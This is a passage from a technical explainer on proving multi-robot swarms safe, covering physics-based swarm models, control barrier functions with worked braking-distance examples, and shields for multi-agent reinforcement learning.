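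With up to 30% obstacle cover, the speeds still rose linearly across the corridor, but less steeply. Adding obstacles therefore had roughly the same effect as slowing the wall. A designer could use this to correct the prediction, but would first need to know how many obstacles there were, which may be unknown when a search of a collapsed building begins.

The lane speeds are also the most important prediction for the search, because they show how quickly the swarm covers each part of the corridor. The very accurate result for average speed is less surprising, because the simulation draws the robots' speeds from the same gas model that the formula describes. Spears and colleagues say that the experiment partly served to check their code. It showed that the theory matched the simulation, but no real robots had yet moved like the simulated gas.

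### What the prediction guarantees

By "safe", Spears and colleagues mean that the swarm as a whole is predictable and controllable. This is a statistical claim about the group. Suppose 300 robots are spread over 1,000 cells, each just large enough for one robot. The average is 0.3 robots per cell. If the robots' positions are independent, as in an ideal gas, the chance that a given cell contains two or more robots is

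1 − e^(−0.3) (1 + 0.3) ≈ 0.037

At any moment, then, about 37 cells contain robots that overlap, even though the distribution is exactly as even as the theory predicts.

The virtual collisions do not stop robots from touching. In the simulation, the number of collisions in a region depends partly on chance, so two robots can pass through the same spot without bouncing. The chance that a pair bounces depends on how close the robots are but not on the angle between their paths, so a pair heading straight at each other is no more likely to bounce than an equally close pair moving side by side. Real robots would need a separate system to prevent contact.

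The swarm can also leave gaps in its search. Kerr and colleagues warn that robots are not guaranteed to reach the middle of the corridor, far from the walls that drive them along, if several obstacles stand side by side. A robot at the back of the swarm can bounce off an obstacle and head back to the start, with no robots behind it to turn it round. Repulsive forces steer robots round obstacles more reliably, but they can also keep the swarm out of a narrow passage between two buildings.

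Spears and colleagues argue that engineering safety into every member of a large swarm is often computationally too difficult because the interactions are so complex. They propose engineering the swarm's properties directly, much as physicists predict the pressure in a tank without following each molecule. In her interview with Muehlhauser, Diana Spears adds that many tasks need only *satisficing* behaviour, meaning behaviour that is good enough but not perfect. She gives controlling an aircraft's wing to prevent a stall as an example of a task that does need precise guarantees.

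This answer is convincing for a search by cheap robots that can bump into each other without harm. If three of 300 robots get lost, the others will probably still cover the corridor. But when a single collision could injure somebody, a proof about every robot is still necessary, even if it is difficult. Diana Spears accepts this, and suggests putting a monitor above the physics-based controller for cases that need strict guarantees.

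### When a parameter changes

Many changes that would invalidate a proof about a finite-state plan only change the numbers in a physics-based prediction. If the swarm speeds up because someone raised the temperature, engineers can put the new temperature into the same formula without searching a new set of states.

| Change | Effect on the prediction |
|---|---|
| The temperature of a gas swarm quadruples | The average speed doubles |
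| The virtual wall speed halves | The predicted speed in every lane halves |
| Robots leave a lattice | The value of *G* at which clusters break up stays the same |
| A swarm that spreads by repulsion starts with 50 robots instead of 100 | The robots' typical speed falls by about 30% |

The last row comes from the other gas model in Kerr and colleagues' paper, in which robots only repel each other. If all *N* robots start bunched together and each pair stores energy *V*, the total energy is V N(N − 1)/2, all of which turns into motion as the robots spread out. With masses of 1, the average squared speed is then V(N − 1), which does depend on the number of robots. Simulations matched this formula to within 0.07%. The model follows fixed rules without random bounces, so it is easier to predict than the kinetic-theory version. Kerr and colleagues would choose the kinetic-theory version where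 an enemy must not be able to guess a robot's next move.

Even when the changed parameter is known, these predictions have two limits. First, the formulas for average speed and even distribution describe a swarm that has settled down. In one experiment, Kerr and colleagues ran the simulation for 50,000 time steps to let it settle. Just after a change, the swarm fits neither the old prediction nor the new one. Second, a small change can have a large effect near a threshold. Lowering *G* from 1,200 to 1,100 hardly affects the clusters in the standard lattice, but lowering it from 700 to 600 breaks them all up.

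### Robots that learn their own forces

In the cases above, the whole swarm switches to a new value together. *Distributed Agent Evolution with Dynamic Adaptation to Local Unexpected Scenarios* (Hettiarachchi, Spears and colleagues, 2006) describes a method, DAEDALUS, that lets each robot change its own force law while it works.

The robots use the Lennard-Jones force, which physicists use to model interactions between molecules. It repels strongly at short distances and attracts weakly at longer ones. Before deployment, an evolutionary algorithm searched for good parameters by repeatedly keeping, combining and slightly altering the best candidates. It ran 100 candidates for 100 generations and tested each on 50 random obstacle courses, or about half a million simulated runs in total. Candidates lost points if robots hit obstacles, broke formation or failed to reach the goal.

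The researchers then put 60 simulated robots in a harder setting. The obstacles had three times the radius and covered over 16% of the area instead of about 5%, and the robots' top speed was 1.5 times higher. Every robot started with a slightly different copy of the evolved parameters. Robots lost fitness when they hit obstacles, and a robot that met a fitter one copied its parameters for avoiding obstacles.

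The course had five goals in a row. At first, the number of robots that hit an obstacle was about 36% of the number that survived. After two goals this ratio was well under 5%, because the robots had evolved a stronger repulsion from obstacles. However, only about 43% of the original robots reached the last goal, as many got stuck in dead ends. In another experiment, stuck robots also altered the forces between themselves and their neighbours or, if alone, their attraction to the goal. This raised survival to 68%. When the researchers ran the slow evolutionary search on the harder task instead, 78% survived.

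Learning during the mission thus came fairly close to the offline result without another half a million simulations, but only after over a third of the robots had hit something. The simulation assumes that damaged robots can be repaired at each goal, which may suit cheap ground robots but not aircraft. Gordon proved that deleting a transition preserves a verified property, but no similar proof accompanies these random changes to the force law.

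Differences that robots learn can also invalidate a physics model. The forces between two real particles are equal and opposite, as are those between two robots with the same force law. Suppose robot A has learned to prefer a spacing of 16 and robot B a spacing of 20. When they are 18 apart, A moves towards B to narrow the gap, while B moves away to widen it. A can go on chasing B indefinitely, although no outside force acts on either of them. No pair of ordinary particles does this, so an energy calculation that assumes one shared force law no longer applies.

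In *Distributed adaptive swarm for obstacle avoidance*, Hettiarachchi and Spears (2009) extended the method so that robots also learn how much to experiment. They modelled obstacles that block a robot's view, too. Robots could still get stuck where the pull of the goal and the push of the obstacles cancelled out, a problem they largely left to later work.

### Vehicles that cannot move like particles

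Early physics-based models of swarms treated each robot as a point particle, which can immediately move in any direction, whereas a car has to turn first and an aeroplane can't stop in flight. Apker and Potter (2012), in *Robotic Swarms as Solids, Liquids and Gasses*, call this a weakness of the early work because the simulations led people to expect too much of real vehicles. They cite earlier research in which robots with a limited turning rate formed worse lattices under the same forces. If the calculated forces repeatedly require a motion that the vehicles can't perform in time, the whole swarm can become unstable.

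They address this by representing each vehicle as a dumbbell, with one particle at the back and one at the front that in effect tows the vehicle. Virtual forces on the two particles together produce a speed and a turning rate, which the software keeps within the vehicle's limits.

Apker and Potter then match the type of motion to the vehicle:

- In solid mode, vehicles gather in a formation and stop relative to each other. This works only if their ranges of speed overlap, so aircraft can't form a lattice with ground robots.
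- In liquid mode, they follow smooth paths round obstacles, like water round a stone.
- In gas mode, they keep moving and change only their direction. This suits aeroplanes, and also robots that don't know their own position well enough to hold a place in a formation.

With the more realistic model, lattices are slightly less regular and motion is less smooth. In solid mode, a formation of five or more dumbbell vehicles could follow a target only at less than 2% of a single vehicle's top speed, because the vehicles had to keep turning. When each vehicle also aligned its heading with its neighbours', the formation could move at full speed.

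A steep force law holds vehicles more precisely in place, but it also turns a small error in measured position into a large command, and one vehicle's correction then disturbs its neighbours. Apker and Potter therefore define a small zone around the correct spacing within which a vehicle can settle without disturbing the others.

The dumbbell makes the approach more practical but makes the robots less like the particles in the original calculations. The formula for G_t, for example, has no term for turning rate. Its 6% accuracy was for point particles, so it would need new tests for cars or aeroplanes.

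### Predicting the density instead of the particles

Recent work often leaves individual robots out of the main calculation. NYU's *Controling large-scale multiagent systems in a ring* describes the general idea, which is to treat the swarm as a fluid, work out how to control the fluid, and then convert the result into a command for each robot. Such models are often called *mean-field* models, because each robot responds to the average effect of all the others.

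A common choice is the Fokker–Planck equation, which describes how the density ρ of robots changes at each place:

∂ρ/∂t = −∇·(ρu) + D∇²ρ

The first term on the right describes robots moving at the commanded velocity *u*, and the second describes how random motion of strength *D* spreads them out. The equation is the same size for a hundred robots as for a million.

*Banach Control Barrier Functions for Large-Scale Swarm Control* (2026) notes that good methods already exist for steering a density, but few guarantee the safety of the whole swarm. It is one of several recent papers that add barrier functions to density models to keep the density within a safe set. *It Is Much Safer to Be Sparse than Connected* (2026) does this with the Fokker–Planck equation and proves that its controller maintains the safety constraints. In simulations with errors in the robots' positions and movements, the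 controller kept the swarm safe when a leading alternative failed to. A faster version also worked in an experiment with six robots.

The effect of a density limit on individual robots depends on how many there are. Suppose a controller guarantees that at most 1% of the density is ever in front of a fire exit. With 1,000 robots, this allows an average of up to ten there. With six robots, the average is at most 0.06, so by Markov's inequality the chance that any robot is there at a given moment is at most 6%. In both cases, the limit doesn't guarantee that no robot ever enters the area.

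These models also need to cover more realistic vehicles, whose motors usually change acceleration. Acceleration changes a robot's velocity, which in turn changes the swarm's density. The control therefore doesn't appear in the first derivative of the quantity that the barrier function limits, so the basic method can't use it to enforce the limit. *Higher-Order Mean-Field Control Barrier Functions* (2026) extends a framework presented at a 2025 control conference to cover such systems.

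The approximation itself can be poor for swarms of realistic size, according to results in *FISC* by Kolluri, Waheed and Hasnain (2026). They defined velocity, density, pressure and temperature directly from the motion of a limited number of robots. They simulated about 1,000 quadcopters flying as if through a tunnel that narrows from 3 m to 1.5 m, and compared the results with a fluid simulation. The normalised errors were between 0.15 and 0.9 for velocity and between 0.61 and 0.98 for density, where zero would be a perfect match. Kolluri and colleagues regard this as evidence that the approach is feasible, but the density errors are much too large for a safety argument. The narrowest part of the tunnel has a quarter of the original cross-section, so in a steady flow the drones must either speed up or crowd together. If they kept the same speed, their density would quadruple and the typical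 distance between them would shrink by about 37%.

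## Keeping robots apart with barrier functions

Two robots in a swarm can collide even when the swarm's density and average speed exactly match a physics model's predictions. Ruling out collisions requires a condition for each pair of robots, based on how quickly the two can stop. A *safety filter* can enforce that condition. It sits between a robot's controller and its motors, and changes commands only as much as needed to keep a safety property true. Because the filter acts only on the controller's commands, the controller can be a fixed plan, a force law or a learned program, and changing it doesn't void the safety proof. The proof does depend on how quickly the robots can stop, so it may no longer hold if their brakes change.

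### How much room two robots need

In *Safety Barrier Certificates for Collisions-Free Multirobot Systems*, Wang, Ames and Egerstedt (2017) start from the braking distance. They treat each robot as a point whose controller chooses its acceleration, up to a limit. Let *d* be the distance between robots A and B, *c* the speed at which that distance is shrinking, and a_A and a_B their braking limits.

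If both brake fully, *c* falls by a_A + a_B every second and reaches zero after c/(a_A + a_B) seconds. It falls steadily, so its average over that time is c/2, and the robots come c²/(2(a_A + a_B)) closer. To stay at least *D* apart, they need

d ≥ D + c² / (2(a_A + a_B))

Two robots approaching head-on, each at 3 m/s, have a closing speed of 6 m/s. If each can brake at 2 m/s² and they must stay 1 m apart, they need a gap of 1 + 36/8 = 5.5 m.

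If wear halves the braking of both robots to 1 m/s², they need a gap of 1 + 36/4 = 10 m, so the 6 m gap that was safe with good brakes is now unsafe. If they braked fully from 6 m, they would still be closing at 4 m/s when they reached the 1 m limit. If only B's brakes wear, the pair needs 7 m, so 6 m is still too little, and A's own behaviour would not reveal the problem.

The closing speed includes only motion along the line between the robots. Two robots passing on parallel tracks have a closing speed of zero when they are side by side. Robots moving apart need no limit.

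### The barrier function

Turning the inequality round gives the fastest closing speed from which the pair can still stop in time. The *barrier function* is the difference between that speed and the actual one:

h = √(2(a_A + a_B)(d − D)) − c

A pair with positive *h* could approach each other slightly faster and still brake in time, but if *h* is negative, even full braking is too late. The safe set consists of the states in which *h* is at least zero for every pair. For the head-on pair at 6 m, *h* is 6.32 − 6 = 0.32 m/s with good brakes and 4.47 − 6 = −1.53 m/s with worn ones.

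To keep the robots in the safe set, the filter limits how fast *h* may fall:

dh/dt ≥ −γh³

Here γ is a positive number that the designer chooses. When *h* is large, it is allowed to fall quickly. As *h* approaches zero, the permitted rate of fall shrinks, and once *h* reaches zero it is not allowed to fall further.

We can check that this works by letting *h* fall as fast as the condition permits. The equation dh/dt = −γh³ has the solution

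h(t) = h₀ / √(1 + 2γh₀²t)

where h₀ is the starting value. With h₀ = 2 and γ = 1, *h* is down to 0.22 after ten seconds. It keeps shrinking but never reaches zero. A system that obeys the condition cannot fall below this curve, so if it starts in the safe set, it stays there. If a disturbance pushes *h* below zero anyway, −γh³ becomes positive, and the condition then requires *h* to rise.

The argument works only if, at every moment, some permitted command meets the condition. Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026) state in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* that, for a smooth function *h* whose slope is not zero at the boundary, a controller can keep the system in the set if and only if, at every point where *h* = 0, some permitted command stops *h* from falling.

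For a head-on approach, the condition becomes a limit on the combined braking *b* of the two robots:

b ≥ (a_A + a_B) c / √(2(a_A + a_B)(d − D)) − γh³

The table applies this to the pair with good brakes and γ = 1. In each row, the robots are still closing at 6 m/s.

| Gap | Fastest safe closing speed | h | Combined braking required |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 8.49 m/s | 2.49 m/s | None |
| 8 m | 7.48 m/s | 1.48 m/s | None |
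| 7 m | 6.93 m/s | 0.93 m/s | 2.66 m/s² |
| 6 m | 6.32 m/s | 0.32 m/s | 3.76 m/s² |
| 5.5 m | 6.00 m/s | 0 | 4.00 m/s², the most they can do |

A smaller γ makes the filter intervene earlier. With γ = 0.1, it would already require 2.88 m/s² at a gap of 8 m.

### The smallest change to each command

Several combinations of commands usually meet the condition, so the filter chooses the one closest to what the controllers asked for. At each step it solves a small optimisation problem:

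minimise Σ ‖u_i − û_i‖², subject to one inequality per pair and each robot's acceleration limit

Here û_i is the acceleration that robot *i*'s controller requests, and u_i is the one the robot carries out. The inequalities are linear in the accelerations, which makes this a *quadratic program*, a type of problem that computers solve quickly. If the requested accelerations already satisfy every inequality, the filter does not change them.

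Suppose the head-on pair is 7 m apart and both controllers command constant speed. The robots' braking must total 2.66 m/s², and the smallest change to their commands that achieves this is for each to brake at 1.33 m/s². If A's controller already commands braking at its limit of 2 m/s², B has to brake at only 0.66 m/s².

Two robots that are far apart don't need an inequality. Wang, Ames and Egerstedt use the robots' top speeds, acceleration limits and γ to calculate a radius beyond which no permitted command can break the pair's condition.

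### Sharing the work

In the version above, a central computer needs the position, speed and requested command of every robot. Each robot can instead run its own filter and take a share of the pair's constraint in proportion to its braking limit. The two shares add up to the whole constraint, so the proof still holds. But robot B no longer receives A's requested command, so at 7 m it must brake at 1.33 m/s² even if A is already braking at 2 m/s².

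In exchange, the calculation stays small however large the swarm is. On a laptop, Wang and colleagues measured these times per step:

| Robots | Central filter | Each robot's own filter |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 11.8 ms | 6.00 ms |
| 60 | 28.8 ms | 5.99 ms |
| 100 | 238.3 ms | 8.05 ms |

They also simulated 20 robots on a circle, each trying to reach the opposite side through the middle. No robots collided in either version. In the published snapshots, the robots had cleared the crowded centre by step 1,000 with the central filter, but only by step 5,000 with their own filters.

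Dividing the avoidance constraint between robots in proportion to their braking limits suits mixed teams, since the more agile robots do more of the avoiding. Wang, Ames and Egerstedt (2016), in *Safety Barrier Certificates for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems*, tested this with three Khepera robots, 13 cm wide, and a 41 cm Magellan robot. The Kheperas could accelerate or brake at 2 m/s² and the Magellan at 0.5 m/s², so a Khepera paired with the Magellan takes 80% of the constraint. The robots' controllers ignored collisions and sent them across a rectangle to swap corners. When they met, the Kheperas turned aside while the Magellan kept going, and all four reached their goals.

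The 2017 paper reports a similar trial in which eight Kheperas swapped places in a confined space within about 15 seconds. In another, five robots travelled in formation between fixed obstacles, and the filter changed the formation's shape so they could pass. These trials show that the filter works on physical robots. However, a motion-capture system tracked the robots in the mixed-team trial, and robots with only their own sensors would have less accurate position estimates.

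Wang and colleagues proved that two robots with different values of γ are as safe as two that both use a weighted average of those values. A robot can therefore become more or less cautious while it works, without a new safety check. The researchers compare this to giving an ambulance priority in traffic.

### A partner that does not brake

The 5.5 m gap assumes that both robots react. If B keeps driving at 3 m/s, only A's braking reduces the closing speed, and the pair needs 1 + 36/4 = 10 m, the same gap as when both had worn brakes. A would also have to stop and then reverse until it was backing away at 3 m/s. If A starts to brake at 5.5 m, the pair crosses the 1 m limit while still closing at 4.2 m/s.

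The remedy is not to rely on braking that may not happen. Wang and colleagues treat a moving obstacle as a robot that cannot brake, provided its speed is constant. People can also speed up, so *Ontology-Compiled Control Barrier Functions for Heterogeneous Robot Teams* (Wu, Ghoreishi and colleagues, 2026) subtracts the greatest acceleration it assumes for a person from the robot's braking limit. If a robot can brake at 2 m/s² and a person may accelerate towards it at 0.5 m/s², the filter counts on only 1.5 m/s². With a closing speed of 1.8 m/s, the robot then needs 1.08 m on top of the required distance. Somebody who starts to run may exceed the assumed acceleration, in which case the proof no longer applies.

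### When no command satisfies every constraint

Three robots can be in danger even when every pair looks safe. Suppose robots must stay at least 1 m apart and can accelerate at up to 2 m/s² along either axis of the floor plan. Robot M stands still while L and R approach it from opposite sides at 0.6 m/s, each 1.05 m away. L and M need to be 1 + 0.36/8 = 1.045 m apart, so their barrier function is positive, as is the one for M and R. L and R are much farther apart than they need to be.

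But L's calculation relies on M backing away from L, and R's relies on M backing away from R, and M cannot do both. L and R each need 9 cm to stop on their own, which leaves both of them 96 cm from M. Dodging sideways in the 0.3 seconds available would increase this to at most 98 cm. Whatever the three robots do, at least one pair breaks the limit.

Wu and colleagues proved that such states always exist for three robots of this kind. Assuming weaker brakes than the robots really have doesn't remove the problem in large teams. With the filter set to assume only a tenth of each robot's braking, twelve robots in a line are enough to bring the problem back. The pairwise proof therefore guarantees that the robots stay apart only as long as a solution exists.

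In 2017, Wang and colleagues proposed having robots brake to a standstill whenever the optimisation has no solution. This requires a stricter barrier function, because the basic one only ensures that the closing speed can reach zero, and that may require one robot to speed up.

Suppose A drives at 3 m/s behind B, which drives at 1 m/s in the same direction. Their closing speed is 2 m/s, and the basic condition requires a gap of only 1.5 m because A can brake while B accelerates away. If both brake, A travels 2.25 m and B only 0.25 m, so they need 3 m. The stricter barrier requires 3.25 m because it keeps every point on A's stopping path at least *D* from every point on B's. For the head-on pair, it still requires 5.5 m. In a simulation with two robots, the stricter filter intervened for a total of 5.4 seconds, compared with 4.5 seconds for the basic one.

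*Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Xu, Sayed and Alrifaee, 2026) extends the idea of a standstill with a filter that accepts a command only if every vehicle could then brake to a stop along its route without a collision. The filter can therefore always accept braking as the next command. It models vehicles as rectangles because circles would waste much of a narrow lane. In a simulation with recorded roundabout traffic of 1,264 human-driven vehicles, the filtered vehicles had no collisions, and their median travel time was 14% shorter than the human drivers'. The guarantee assumes that all the automated vehicles cooperate and exchange their states and routes without delay.

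### Dividing responsibility better

Sometimes the robots could satisfy all the constraints, but not with their fixed shares. Suppose M again stands between L and R, and each neighbouring pair must brake by 2 m/s² in total. With equal shares, M must accelerate at 1 m/s² away from both L and R, which is impossible. If L and R each take the full 2 m/s², M can stay where it is and both constraints hold.

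*Exact Feasibility Certification and Optimal Responsibility Allocation for Multi-Robot CBF Safety Filters* (Sah and Keshavan, 2026) calculates the best division of responsibility among the robots. The method compares what the constraints require of each robot with what its motors can supply, then chooses the shares that leave the most constrained robot as much margin as possible. The comparison also shows when a different γ or stronger motors would help and when neither would.

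In 320 paired simulations, the new shares reduced the proportion of control steps without a solution from about 50% to 6.2%. The number of runs with a safety violation fell from 118 out of 160 to 24 out of 160, which is still 15% of runs. In 94% of 52 events where no solution existed, the method identified an interaction that, when relaxed, made the problem solvable again. An engineer can use this to redesign a crossing, for example, but relaxing a distance limit around a person is rarely acceptable.

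*Learning Probabilistic Responsibility Allocations for Multi-Agent Interactions* (2026) describes another approach, which changes the objective rather than the shares by using weights to control how far each agent departs from its desired command. If A's changes have three times the weight of B's in the head-on example at 7 m, A brakes at 0.67 m/s² and B at 2.0 m/s², instead of 1.33 m/s² each. The total braking is the same, so the pair is equally safe, and a loaded robot can keep most of its speed while an empty one yields.

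### Robots that block each other

Two robots that meet exactly head-on may both stop and stay there. The filter has kept them safely 1 m apart, but neither will reach its goal. Wang and colleagues define a *deadlock* as a robot standing still while its controller commands it to move.

A kind of traffic rule resolves most deadlocks. If a single constraint blocks a robot, the filter turns part of the requested command to the left. If the robot is stuck between two constraints, the filter loosens the left one and tightens the right one. Every robot follows the same rule, so they circle each other clockwise instead of dodging to the same side, which could still happen if the filter used random nudges.

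The rule cannot help a robot that has no room to move. That robot has to wait for the others. Where the rule does apply, the researchers proved only that the robot starts to move again, so it could still circle without ever arriving. A safety filter has no information about the controller's goal, so showing that every robot eventually reaches its goal requires a separate proof.

### Late information and occasional decisions

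The rate condition must hold at every instant, but real filters act on slightly old information and then keep each command fixed for a short time. Suppose the head-on robots receive each other's positions 0.2 seconds late. At a steady closing speed of 6 m/s, they are 1.2 m closer than in their latest data, so they need 6.7 m rather than 5.5 m. If both might have accelerated towards each other at 2 m/s² during the delay, they need about 8.1 m. Engineers can add this extra distance if they know the longest possible delay. If messages can be lost, no fixed margin is enough. *Learning Safe Control for Multi-Robot Systems* (Garg, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) lists delays and other communication problems among the open challenges.

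The time between decisions matters in a similar way. At a gap of 8 m, the filter with γ = 1 requires no braking. If it runs every 0.05 seconds, the gap has shrunk to 7.7 m by the next check. If it runs every 0.5 seconds, the gap has shrunk to 5 m, and the robots can no longer stop in time.

Xu and colleagues point out that local sharing has a further weakness over long steps. At a single instant, the effects of the two robots' motions on their distance add up, but over a longer step they don't. Suppose two robots are 1.1 m apart on an east–west line, and each plans to move 0.5 m north and 0.1 m towards the other. If only one moved, the distance would grow to 1.12 m. If both move, it shrinks to 0.9 m. Two checks that each cover only one robot's motion would miss the violation.

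Xu and colleagues solve this by stating and splitting the constraint for a whole control step, but their guarantee applies only at the moments when the controller acts, not between them. Wu and colleagues hold each command for 0.05 seconds and use a 5 cm margin, but they don't calculate whether that margin is large enough.

### Adding a new kind of robot

When a new robot model joins a mixed team, its filter needs to know which distances apply to it and how hard it can brake. Wu and colleagues derive the distances from an *ontology*, a structured description of the types of robots, loads and zones and the relations between them. If a new machine is classed as a drone, every rule about drones applies to it automatically.

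Such classes don't determine braking limits, since a heavy drone is still a drone but stops more slowly. Wu and colleagues therefore use a separate test, under which an existing model's proof also covers a new model if the same rules apply to both and the new one can produce every acceleration the old one could. For their robots, this means the new model can brake at least as hard as the old one.

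They showed what happens without this test by sending a heavy drone towards a person walking straight at it, while the filter used the braking limit of an ordinary drone. With γ = 1, the drone met a constraint it could not satisfy in 1% of the encounters. With γ = 30, this happened in all of them, and 48% ended in a violation, with the drone coming as close as 0.75 m when the required distance was 1 m. When the filter used the heavy drone's own limit, there were no failures at any value of γ. A small γ can therefore hide a wrong braking limit, because the robot brakes early and seldom needs its full braking power.

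A change of task can also change a robot's safety constraints. In the same simulated warehouse, an ordinary load had to stay at least 0.8 m from people and a hazardous one at least 2 m. A robot that picks up a hazardous load 1.5 m from a person therefore violates the constraint immediately, even if it is standing still. To prevent this, the filter delays a pickup until the new constraint would hold with some margin. In one scenario without this check, 217 pickups began too close to a person.

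In the full simulations, each 12 × 12 m area contained eight robots and four people who ignored the robots. Without a filter, every run had a violation. With a filter written only for the original models, 89–100% of runs with new robots, loads or combinations had a violation. The ontology-based filter reduced this to 20–40%, but with 32 robots in a larger warehouse, 70% of runs had a violation. Every violation occurred after an agent's constraints contradicted each other. With training, the robots' controllers learned to avoid some of these conflicts, and the share of runs with a violation fell to 11–65% across all the scenarios.

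These figures make the behaviour look worse than it was. The median deepest intrusion was 10–17% of the required distance, and in over half the cases the robot was not moving towards the person or robot it came too close to. But the figures still show that a barrier function for each pair does not guarantee safety in a crowd.

### When the physics changes

Even when a solution exists, the filter depends on an accurate motion model. *Neural Barriers* (Pan, Catellani and colleagues, 2026) represents the true motion as the known model plus an unknown error, which may come from wind, a payload or anything else the model leaves out. There are three main ways to handle that error.

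A *robust* barrier assumes the worst error within a fixed bound. If wear could reduce braking from 2 m/s² to no less than 1 m/s², the filter always assumes 1 m/s², and the head-on pair always needs 10 m. The proof holds however suddenly the braking changes within that range, but robots with new brakes stay 4.5 m farther apart than necessary. If the braking falls to 0.8 m/s², the pair needs 12.25 m and the proof no longer holds.

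An *adaptive* barrier estimates the unknown quantity during operation. Pan and colleagues explain that robust adaptive barriers, which also allow for errors in the estimate, usually assume that the model error follows a known formula with constant but unknown coefficients. A payload of unknown mass fits this assumption well, but a gust of wind may not. If the formula is wrong, the guarantee no longer holds, however good the coefficient estimates are.

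Wang and colleagues used a simple form of adaptation in their mixed teams. A robot that doesn't know a neighbour's acceleration limit starts with a low estimate and raises it when it sees the neighbour accelerate harder. They proved that this is safe as long as no estimate exceeds the true limit. Starting low makes sense because raising an estimate only increases the safety margin *h*, whereas lowering one can make it negative. For example, if the estimate for the pair at 6 m drops from 2 to 1 m/s² per robot, *h* falls at once from 0.32 to −1.53 m/s.

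However, the update rule never lowers its estimate of how hard a neighbour can brake. If a neighbour once braked at 2 m/s², the estimate stays at least that high even after wear has reduced its braking to 1 m/s². A faulty measurement could also raise the estimate too far. The method suits robots whose limits are unknown but constant. To handle wear, it would need a rule for lowering the estimate and a limit on how fast the brakes can deteriorate, so that the filter can increase the distance between robots before they need it.

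*Learned error models* estimate the error without a formula for it. Pan and colleagues train a small neural network during flight to predict the difference between the known model and the measured motion. They use *conformal prediction* to turn the network's recent errors into a bound on the next one. With 100 equally weighted measurements and a confidence level of 95%, the bound is the 96th smallest error. Pan and colleagues give recent measurements more weight, since older ones may come from different conditions. The filter allows for the worst error within the bound, so its restrictions are tight at first and loosen as the predictions improve.

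The guarantee requires the true error and the robot's motion to change smoothly, with a limit on how sharply they can vary. Update timing also matters, because the filter runs 100 times a second but the bound is updated only ten times a second and the network only twice. Pan and colleagues report that an earlier learned barrier, which had no error bound, violated its safety limits because training lagged behind the changes.

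To compare the methods, suppose the brakes of both head-on robots have worn until they can slow each robot at only 1.6 m/s², so the pair actually needs 6.6 m between them. The estimates in the table are made up.

| Method | Braking the filter counts on | Gap it requires | What it assumes about change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed model | 2 m/s² | 5.5 m, which is unsafe | The brakes never wear |
| Robust | 1 m/s² | 10 m | Braking never falls below 1 m/s², but can change at any speed within the range |
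| Adaptive, with a correct estimate | 1.6 m/s² | 6.6 m | The form of the change is known, and the estimate keeps up with it |
| Learned, with an estimate of 1.6 ± 0.2 | 1.4 m/s² | 7.4 m | The error varies smoothly, and recent data still represent it |

Pan and colleagues tested their filter on a 38-gram quadcopter that flew a figure of eight past two obstacles in a wind of 7.6 m/s. The quadcopter kept a safe distance from the obstacles, and the filter, which had no training before the flight, became less conservative as it collected data. This is good evidence that the method is fast enough for a very small aircraft. But the trial had one robot and fixed obstacles, so it doesn't show what happens when several robots learn at once and each relies on the others to brake.

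The stated probability applies to each moment separately, as does the limit on robots in the cloakroom's red zone. The filter makes 6,000 decisions a minute. If a 95% bound failed independently in 5% of them, it would fail 300 times a minute, though usually when the robot is far from its limit.

Worn brakes are particularly hard for any method that learns from data, because a robot that always brakes gently never measures its maximum braking, however much data it collects. It would have to brake hard occasionally, with nobody nearby, to find out whether 5.5 m is still enough.

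## Checking controllers trained by machine learning

A safety filter can correct almost any controller, but it does not improve the controller. If a robot has learned to steer towards its neighbours, its filter has to override it constantly, and in a crowd the filter may find no safe command. To make the controller itself safe, engineers can either restrict training so that it can only produce safe controllers, or train without that restriction and check the result.

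Most of these controllers come from *reinforcement learning*, in which a program tries actions, receives rewards or penalties, and adjusts its policy to earn more reward. The policy is usually a neural network. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights and adds the results, often replacing a negative sum with zero before passing it on. A network can have hundreds of thousands of weights, so nobody can review it line by line the way they could review a rover's plan.

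### Choosing among controllers already proved safe

In *Lyapunov Design for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Perkins and Barto (2002) let the learner choose only among several ready-made controllers at each moment. Engineers design those controllers so that any sequence of choices is safe. The safety proof doesn't depend on the learning algorithm, so it holds from the first random trial onwards.

The design relies on a *Lyapunov function*, a quantity that every available controller changes in the same direction. Suppose a robot is 12 m from its dock, and every controller shortens the remaining route by at least 0.5 m per step. The robot then docks within 24 steps even if it picks controllers at random, and learning can only affect how much sooner it arrives.

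When a learner switches between controllers, all of them must preserve the same safe set or make progress on the same function, because proving each one safe separately is not enough. For example, one controller might steer round a pillar to the left and another to the right. Both are safe, but a learner that switches between them ten times a second could drive straight into the pillar.

In a team, the proof must also cover every combination of the robots' choices, unless the engineers can prove safety pair by pair. With this method, the learner can never do better than the best sequence of the controllers it was given.

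### How to compute a shield

A *shield* is a safety filter computed from a finite model. It leaves the learner more freedom because it blocks only actions that could make a violation unavoidable.

The two warehouse robots can show how this works. Suppose each robot may now wait in the aisle or at the shelf, but must keep moving through the depot and the back corridor. As before, the robots must never be in the aisle together. The computation works backwards from the violation:

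1. Mark the joint state with both robots in the aisle as unsafe.
2. Mark any state from which every joint action leads to an unsafe state. If both robots are in the depot, both must drive into the aisle, so this state is unsafe too.
3. Repeat. If both are in the back corridor, both must drive into the depot, so this state is also unsafe.
4. Stop when a round adds nothing. If both are at the shelf, one can wait, so this state is safe.

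Thirteen of the sixteen joint states remain. In each, the shield permits exactly the joint actions that lead to another of the thirteen. When both robots are at the shelf and try to leave, the shield makes one wait, three minutes before they would have met in the aisle.

As with other safety filters, the robots can keep learning behind the shield without a recheck, provided they choose only among the actions in its model. A new action requires a new shield, because the shield is reliable only if its model is accurate. Suppose A gains the shortcut from the shelf to the depot, and the shield still treats it as an ordinary departure to the back corridor. With A at the shelf and B in the back corridor, the shield lets A leave. Both robots arrive in the depot, and a minute later both are in the aisle.

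### Dividing a shield among regions

A shield for the whole group has to cover every joint state, so the computation it needs grows exponentially with the number of agents, as in model checking. *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2021) therefore also proposes *factored* shields, each of which covers part of the state space instead of particular agents.

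At every step, the algorithm works out which shields are responsible for each agent, and every agent has at least one. Each shield then checks the actions of the agents in its region and replaces any unsafe action with a default, such as staying put. Agents can request to join or leave a shield at border states.

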